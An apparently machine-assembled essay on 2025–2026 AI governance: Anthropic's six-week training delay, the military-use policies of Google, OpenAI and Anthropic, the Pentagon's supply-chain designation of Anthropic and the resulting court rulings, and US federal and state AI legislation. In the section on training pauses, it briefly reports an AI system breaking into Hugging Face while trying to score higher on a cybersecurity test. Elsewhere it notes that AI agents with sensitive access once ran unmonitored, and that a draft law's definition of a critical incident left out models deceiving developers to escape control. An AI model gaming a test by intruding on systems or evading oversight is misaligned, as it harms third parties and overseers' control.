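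Still, Anthropic itself disclosed the failure. In the report, it also disclosed that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had, in one instance, run without monitoring or restrictions. The same blogger admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) that doubting the reports was a mistake, because Anthropic had disclosed much that it did not have to.

METR's criticism of the first report is good evidence that outside reviewers can be frank, but METR had no power to stop anything. A finding that safeguards were inadequate for a dangerous model should have halted training under the old policy, while the new one requires Anthropic to explain itself. Chris Painter of METR had warned in February that without fixed thresholds, the danger might rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

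### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision.

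This is very close to the company's 2023 promise to stop training until the safeguards catch up. But Amodei presented it as a voluntary step, and the delays required by version 3.0 seem not to have applied. He has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have shown that no competitor was close. It delayed anyway, weeks after its rivals had released new models and days after its own stock market debut.

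Other decisions in 2026 fit the same pattern. In July, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training after an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic had also temporarily slowed some of its work before September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

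Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic mainly wanted the time to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned. If other companies continue, one company pausing for a few weeks does little to slow the whole field.

The delay weakens the broadest version of the argument against pausing alone, since Anthropic evidently thought it could wait six weeks while others kept training. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei still considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is another promise to stop, and Anthropic would again decide for itself whether the condition had been met. In January it can resume training, extend the delay or lower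 the standard without asking anyone outside the company.

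## Company bans on military and surveillance use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike a promise to pause training, which restrains only the company that makes it, a ban on military or surveillance use also restrains customers, who can push back. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had such bans and dealt with the same powerful customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Google deleted its ban in 2025. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use in 2024 and in 2026 signed a Pentagon contract whose limits partly repeat existing law. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business and from every company that supplies the military.

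### Google's list of 2018

Google's ban began with a staff protest. The company had been building AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzed drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the following month. Google then said it would not renew the contract. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles only days later. In them, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

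- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would accept a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with generally recognized rules of international law.

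Only Google's ban on weapons was close to absolute, and even that depended on a technology's principal purpose. The ban may not have covered Maven, because software that finds vehicles in drone footage helps analysts understand what is happening on the ground and can also help someone choose a target. The surveillance rule depended on internationally accepted norms, and Google itself would decide which norms counted.

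Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, but it could change them without outside approval and said it would adapt its approach as it learned.

### Google's return to military work

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after more than six and a half years. Fortune (2025) notes that this was weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google kept some of the old wording but replaced the ban with precautions. It promised "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms to keep its work in line with social responsibility, international law and human rights, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports.

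Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments sharing these values should work together. That is a reasonable case for some military work, but it does not explain why Google had to drop its ban on surveillance that violates international norms, since a government guided by those values should not need such surveillance. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC criticized the new wording as vague enough to permit work on weapons.

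The military work grew quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December it launched GenAI.mil, an internal AI platform that ran on Google's Gemini models. The platform had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

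In April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, describes an agreement that covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The parties had not published the detailed terms, so outsiders could not tell whether these exclusions bind the Pentagon or only describe what it already considers unlawful.

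### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". OpenAI then deleted the phrase in a general rewrite of the policy, but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or hurt people. It said some national security work fit its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. There was a good case for narrowing the old wording, because it would have barred an army payroll clerk as well as a drone pilot from using the models for work.

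OpenAI reached its agreement on classified work on 27 February 2026, the same day the government announced its measures against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also published the main clauses, which let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits. Some of these limits add much more to existing law than others.

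| Limit | What it adds to existing rules |
|---|---|
| The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Little, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control |
| Intelligence work must respect the Fourth Amendment (on searches and seizures), surveillance statutes and Pentagon directives | Little, because these rules apply anyway |
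| The Pentagon may not deliberately track or monitor Americans, including with personal data it has bought | A contractual ban that expressly covers commercial data |
| The National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon intelligence agencies may not use the service | A real restriction, until OpenAI signs a new agreement with them |
| The models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters and cleared staff involved | A technical limit that OpenAI can partly enforce itself |

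Repeating a law in a contract still has some value. For example, OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, without waiting for a prosecutor or a court. OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later government could not widen its use of the models by relaxing them. The published text supports this claim best for a Pentagon directive on testing autonomous weapons, which it cites as dated January 2023. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date, so if the Pentagon relaxed that policy, its lawyers could argue that the clause had relaxed too.

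On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the ban on monitoring with purchased data, which was not in the original announcement. The ban matters because the government may not need a warrant to buy phone-location records from a data broker, though it would need one to demand them from a phone company. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance. If an analyst had the model search purchased records for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the search mapped the movements of 10,000 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it was not deliberately monitoring any of them.

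OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards make up for such gaps. It runs its own classifiers and can check whether users cross its red lines. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the contract does not allow. That is true of a drone that has to fight without a connection, but one with a reliable data link could in principle be controlled by a model in the cloud.

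Critics focused on the main clause, which permits "all lawful" use. The Decoder wrote that this wording leaves plenty of room for interpretation, and Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes that the guardrails are based on existing regulations and Pentagon policies. Outsiders also have few ways to check how the parties apply such terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) explains that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

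### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic never had a general ban on military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human approval.

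For some time these limits caused no trouble. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not these two. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

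Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On this reasoning, the limit could end once models improve. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". That concern would remain even if models improved, though new laws might resolve it.

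Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

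Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred any military supplier, even a clothing company, from using Claude for routine work such as invoicing.

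Government lawyers later retreated from this, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, signed the memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. Negotiations continued even so. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

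### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws, and each had its own route through the courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | A 2018 law on technology purchases by federal agencies |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
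| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which alone hears such cases |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the appeals court in Washington refused to do the same on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals judges thought the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict outweighed the financial risk to one company.

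### Why the California court found retaliation

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech on public matters, including speech by companies. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

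Much of the evidence on motive came from the government's own statements. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael argued in his memorandum that the company had become riskier partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The limits had been in place for two years while officials praised the company, and no one in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so by that argument, accepting the contract would not have removed the alleged risk.

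The technical case against Anthropic had also weakened. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model after handing it over, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

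Lin also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a fair procedure and violated section 3252. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his own constitutional powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with the company.

### Why the appeals court upheld the other designation

The D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual limits barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably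 doubt that Claude would work when needed.

Section 4713 refers to people who sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant spies and saboteurs, but the majority found that the text does not require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. A company that openly builds refusals into its product can meet this definition.

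Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who subvert technology through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

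The majority's evidence looks weaker when compared with the findings in California. One incident the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the foreign operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two limits at the Pentagon.

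The majority's worry about unpredictability, which also came up at the hearing in May, has some merit. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". But the worry applies just as much to the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the Pentagon continued to buy.

Both courts can be right about the statutes, because "adversary" is narrower than "any person". Their rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. On Katsas's view, Anthropic lost a customer but remained free to argue for AI regulation.

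### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

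Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The California ruling still stood after the September decision, so the agencies it covers could not carry out Trump's wider order, and Hegseth could not enforce his ban on all business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal that ruling too.

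Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon still included its two limits when Lin ruled in late August, six months after the deadline. In October the company was still fighting the exclusion that its refusal had led to.

### Should a supplier limit lawful military uses?

The government's argument is about democratic authority, since voters elect the president and Congress and can replace them, but cannot replace Amodei. According to a Fox News report carried by the radio station WFMD, acting attorney general Todd Blanche welcomed the April court order on these grounds, saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief rather than a technology company.

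Company limits also pose a practical problem, because an officer cannot study the terms of a dozen software companies before responding to an attack. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would understandably not want to phone a supplier while missiles are on their way. Granting exceptions by phone would also make the limits less of a fixed minimum.

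The reply is that elected officials may decide how the military fights without being able to make a particular company help. For example, a company that makes drones for farmers can refuse to arm them, and the army can buy armed drones elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Anthropic could therefore refuse some uses of Claude without being able to block military operations.

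This reply would be weaker if Anthropic were the only supplier, or if every capable supplier had the same ban, because a few companies would then in effect be setting military policy, and the government would have good reason to ask Congress for a law. This was not the case in February 2026, when OpenAI reached an agreement within hours of the announcement against Anthropic.

The democratic argument also assumes that elected representatives have decided what is lawful. For autonomous weapons, OpenAI's contract points to a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle what is lawful either, because it exempts purely military systems. An "all lawful uses" clause can therefore let the department that wants to use a weapon set the limits on its use.

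### Staff pressure, revenue and retaliation

Staff pressure led Google to adopt its ban in 2018, but a similar effort failed in 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former researcher at the company's AI lab, describes trying to stop the classified agreement from the inside. He says senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, and that it then quietly signed. Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, reports that one Google director resigned over the military contracts in June. In October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reported that two more researchers had left. None of this appears to have changed the agreement.

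By the spring of 2026, Google had more to lose than in 2018, when it gave up a single contested project. Much of the Pentagon's workforce was using Gemini, and several rivals were ready to replace it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added two of those rivals' models to the platform in August. The government had also just blacklisted another company for refusing. All of this made an employee protest less likely to succeed, though it is hard to say which factor mattered most.

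At Anthropic, management itself wanted to keep the limits. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so the company could probably afford to lose it. But Anthropic told the California court that the government's other measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts about working with it. Lin's injunction prevented much of this damage, so Anthropic has not yet had to show whether it would keep its limits if it faced the full losses.

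The prospect of government business and a change in how their leaders saw military work seem to have been enough for OpenAI and Google to drop their bans. Retaliation cannot explain it, because OpenAI removed its general ban two years before the clash and Google deleted its list a year before. Neither had publicly faced a threat like Hegseth's. Retaliation may matter more for future bans, because a company considering one now has to weigh the possible loss of other customers as well as the military contract.

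Anthropic's refusal could at most keep Claude out of autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, since the Pentagon could use other models. But it may have led to stricter limits in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI's first published contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Users then rallied to Anthropic and pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon had added the ban on deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data.

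## American AI laws after the change of president in 2025

The Trump administration, which tried to blacklist Anthropic, inherited AI rules from President Biden and the states. Biden's main rules were in an executive order, which President Trump revoked on the day he took office. State laws were harder to remove because Congress would not override them, but Colorado's legislature dismantled the best-known one before it took effect.

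### Biden's 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructs federal agencies. Its main duties for private companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The order required the Commerce Department to demand regular reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

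A company above the threshold had to report how it protected the training run from theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behavior. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

Biden's order required developers to disclose test results to the government, but it set no minimum standard that a model had to meet before release. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the developer had to report this, but the order did not stop the company from selling the model.

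In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished it when Biden left office. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency that wants to repeal one normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons in court.

### What outlived the order

CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online edition of part of the US Code, records the revocation of 20 January 2025 in a note beneath the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which is still in force. Congress passed the act as part of a defense bill, over Trump's veto, in the last weeks of his first term, and it has survived two changes of president. It coordinates federal AI research but places no limits on developers, so nobody had much reason to oppose it.

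Three days after the revocation, Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Much of it survived the review. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI but kept the agencies' chief AI officers and some minimum safeguards, such as testing a system before it affects people's rights. In June, the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had created to test advanced models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Despite the new name, it continued to test models with the developers' agreement.

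The duty to report ended, and for more than a year the Trump administration showed little interest in replacing it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a change of attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. By December, companies in effect needed White House approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A White House group called the SI Force had also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These requirements go further than anything Biden demanded of developers, but Congress has not written them into law, so a later president could drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

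### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, which a president cannot revoke. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority, but its rules keep out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Transformer reports that the Senate's commerce committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of certain federal broadband grants to states.

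On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a margin that overstates the opposition to it. Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who worried about its effects on children and musicians. When Blackburn withdrew from the deal, the moratorium no longer had enough support, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

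Republican leaders failed again that autumn when they tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order against state AI laws. The order could not repeal any of them. *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass et al., 2025), a legal analysis, lists the order's tools: a Justice Department task force to sue states, a process for identifying conflicting state laws, and a threat to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones.

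Federal attempts to override state AI laws face several legal hurdles. A court can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one, but there was hardly any federal AI law to conflict with. The government could argue instead that a state was burdening companies elsewhere in the country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California keep its animal welfare rules for pork, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress has allowed.

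Members of Congress then wrote a series of bills, and the range of state laws they would override shrank over time.

| Date | Measure | State laws affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | "Onerous" laws, through lawsuits and funding threats | No power to repeal them |
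| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Sponsors moved on to a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models | Revised in November |
| September 2026 | Draft by Senate negotiators | State AI laws | Not enacted |
| November and December 2026 | FRONTIER Act (revised), MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | No stronger state laws | Not enacted |

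Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft, which Republican Jay Obernolte wrote with Democrat Lori Trahan. Their July bill responded partly to criticism of that draft and, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, generally left states to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the September draft instead combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

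### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single national rule point out that an AI model is the same product in every state. A start-up that sells hiring software in 20 states might need 20 sets of notices and assessments, with far fewer lawyers than Microsoft has to prepare them. The strictest large state may also set the rule for residents of other states, who can't vote for its legislators.

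In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, arguing that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. But Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that the proposal would have left states their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and decisions about their own use of AI. The main dispute is therefore over who regulates how companies build models.

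The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have displaced state AI laws for ten years without putting a federal rule in their place, and this was the states' simplest objection to it. Forty attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors opposed it.

This reply is weaker against the 2026 bills, which did contain federal duties. But states could still lose protections if those duties replaced their own laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The draft was broader in one respect, since an incident could count as critical before it had harmed anyone. But its definition of a critical incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, which the state laws include. The draft also exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or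 less, however powerful its model.

Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

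A federal minimum does not give companies the single rule they want. If federal law gave a developer 15 days to report an accident and Illinois gave it three, the company would still have to meet the Illinois deadline. Full preemption would solve this problem, but one decision in Washington could then weaken the rule for the whole country, a risk that was hard to dismiss after January 2025. Meanwhile, states kept legislating, and by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had laws on the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

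### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Having fifty state legislatures protects against a policy reversal in Washington, but each state can still weaken or repeal its own laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from using the software. Deployers also needed a risk management program and yearly impact assessments.

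Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a rewrite in the regular session of 2025. In a special session that August, they agreed only to delay the start to 30 June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

In October 2025 Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in mid-March 2026. The legislature adopted it nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the original Act was due to apply, so the original never applied. The new law starts on 1 January 2027.

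Colorado's new law imposes no duty of care and requires no yearly impact assessments. Companies that build or use AI for important decisions must still keep records and meet transparency and disclosure requirements. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a landlord uses software that wrongly rejects tenants from one ethnic group, ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the AI law no longer requires the landlord to check for the problem in advance.

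The federal government put pressure on Colorado. In his December order, Trump criticized Colorado's AI Act by name, saying it might force AI models to give false answers. In April 2026, a federal court stayed enforcement of the Act in a case involving xAI and the Justice Department (Illinois Lawyer Now, *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists*, 2026).

But the dates suggest that Colorado's own politics mattered more than federal pressure. Polis first asked for changes while Biden was president. The working group started two months before Trump's order and published its proposal before the court's stay. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also lists the EU's May 2026 deal to delay its AI Act among the concerns that led to the group's creation, but that deal came after the group had finished. Democrats governed Colorado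 throughout. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* names Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original Act in the state senate, among the replacement's sponsors. Federal pressure probably made the old law harder to defend, but Colorado's leaders had wanted to change it from the start.

### Texas's bans and the need to prove intent

A Texas bill from December 2024 combined bans with duties of care and impact assessments much like Colorado's. In March 2025 its author, the Republican Giovanni Capriglione, replaced it with a bill that kept the bans but dropped most of the duties for private companies. Governor Greg Abbott signed the second bill on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. The bans are now in chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*.

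| Banned practice | Who must obey | What the state must prove about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes | Anyone | Someone built or used the system in a way that "intentionally aims" at this |
| Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment, or violates rights | Government bodies | Intent to assign a social score |
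| Identifying people from biometric data or public images without consent, if gathering the material violates their rights | Government bodies | The purpose of identifying a specific person |
| Infringing rights under the US Constitution | Anyone | Sole intent |
| Unlawful discrimination against protected groups | Anyone | Intent to discriminate; unequal results alone are not enough |
| Making child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone | Sole intent |
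| Sexual text conversations in which the system poses as a child | Anyone | Intentional development or distribution of such a system |

How much the bans achieve depends on the legal standard in the last column. Suppose hiring software rejects 60% of applicants over fifty and 30% of younger ones because its developer trained it on the records of a company that rarely hired older people. Under Colorado's original Act, the attorney general could have asked whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent this. In Texas, the attorney general needs evidence that someone meant to discriminate, such as an email, which rarely exists when a company was only careless.

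"Sole intent" is even harder to prove. The developer of a nudifier that also removes photo backgrounds can claim the app has a second purpose. The EU's new ban could cover such an app because it does not depend on intent alone. A general chatbot with weak filters, like Grok in January 2026, has many other purposes and would normally fall outside the Texas ban.

There is a reasonable argument for requiring intent, since a small developer cannot foresee everything users will do, and a law that punishes only deliberate wrongdoing is clear about what it forbids. But the makers of AI systems do not intend most of the harms that worry people, such as biased hiring and chatbots that encourage a suicidal teenager.

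Only the state attorney general can enforce the bans. The office must run a website for complaints, and it can demand information about a system's purpose and training data. Before suing, it must give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it could not. Continuing violations carry fines of up to $40,000 a day. A large developer could easily pay one fine, so the deterrent depends on how many violations a court counts.

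The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* also gives a defense to companies that find a violation through internal review while following a recognized risk framework. It names one framework, a guide to generative AI that federal officials wrote under Biden's 2023 order. Part of Biden's policy therefore has legal effect in a Republican state more than a year after Trump revoked the order.

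A Texas law preempts AI rules made by the state's cities and counties and lets companies test systems for up to 36 months with protection from enforcement, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*.

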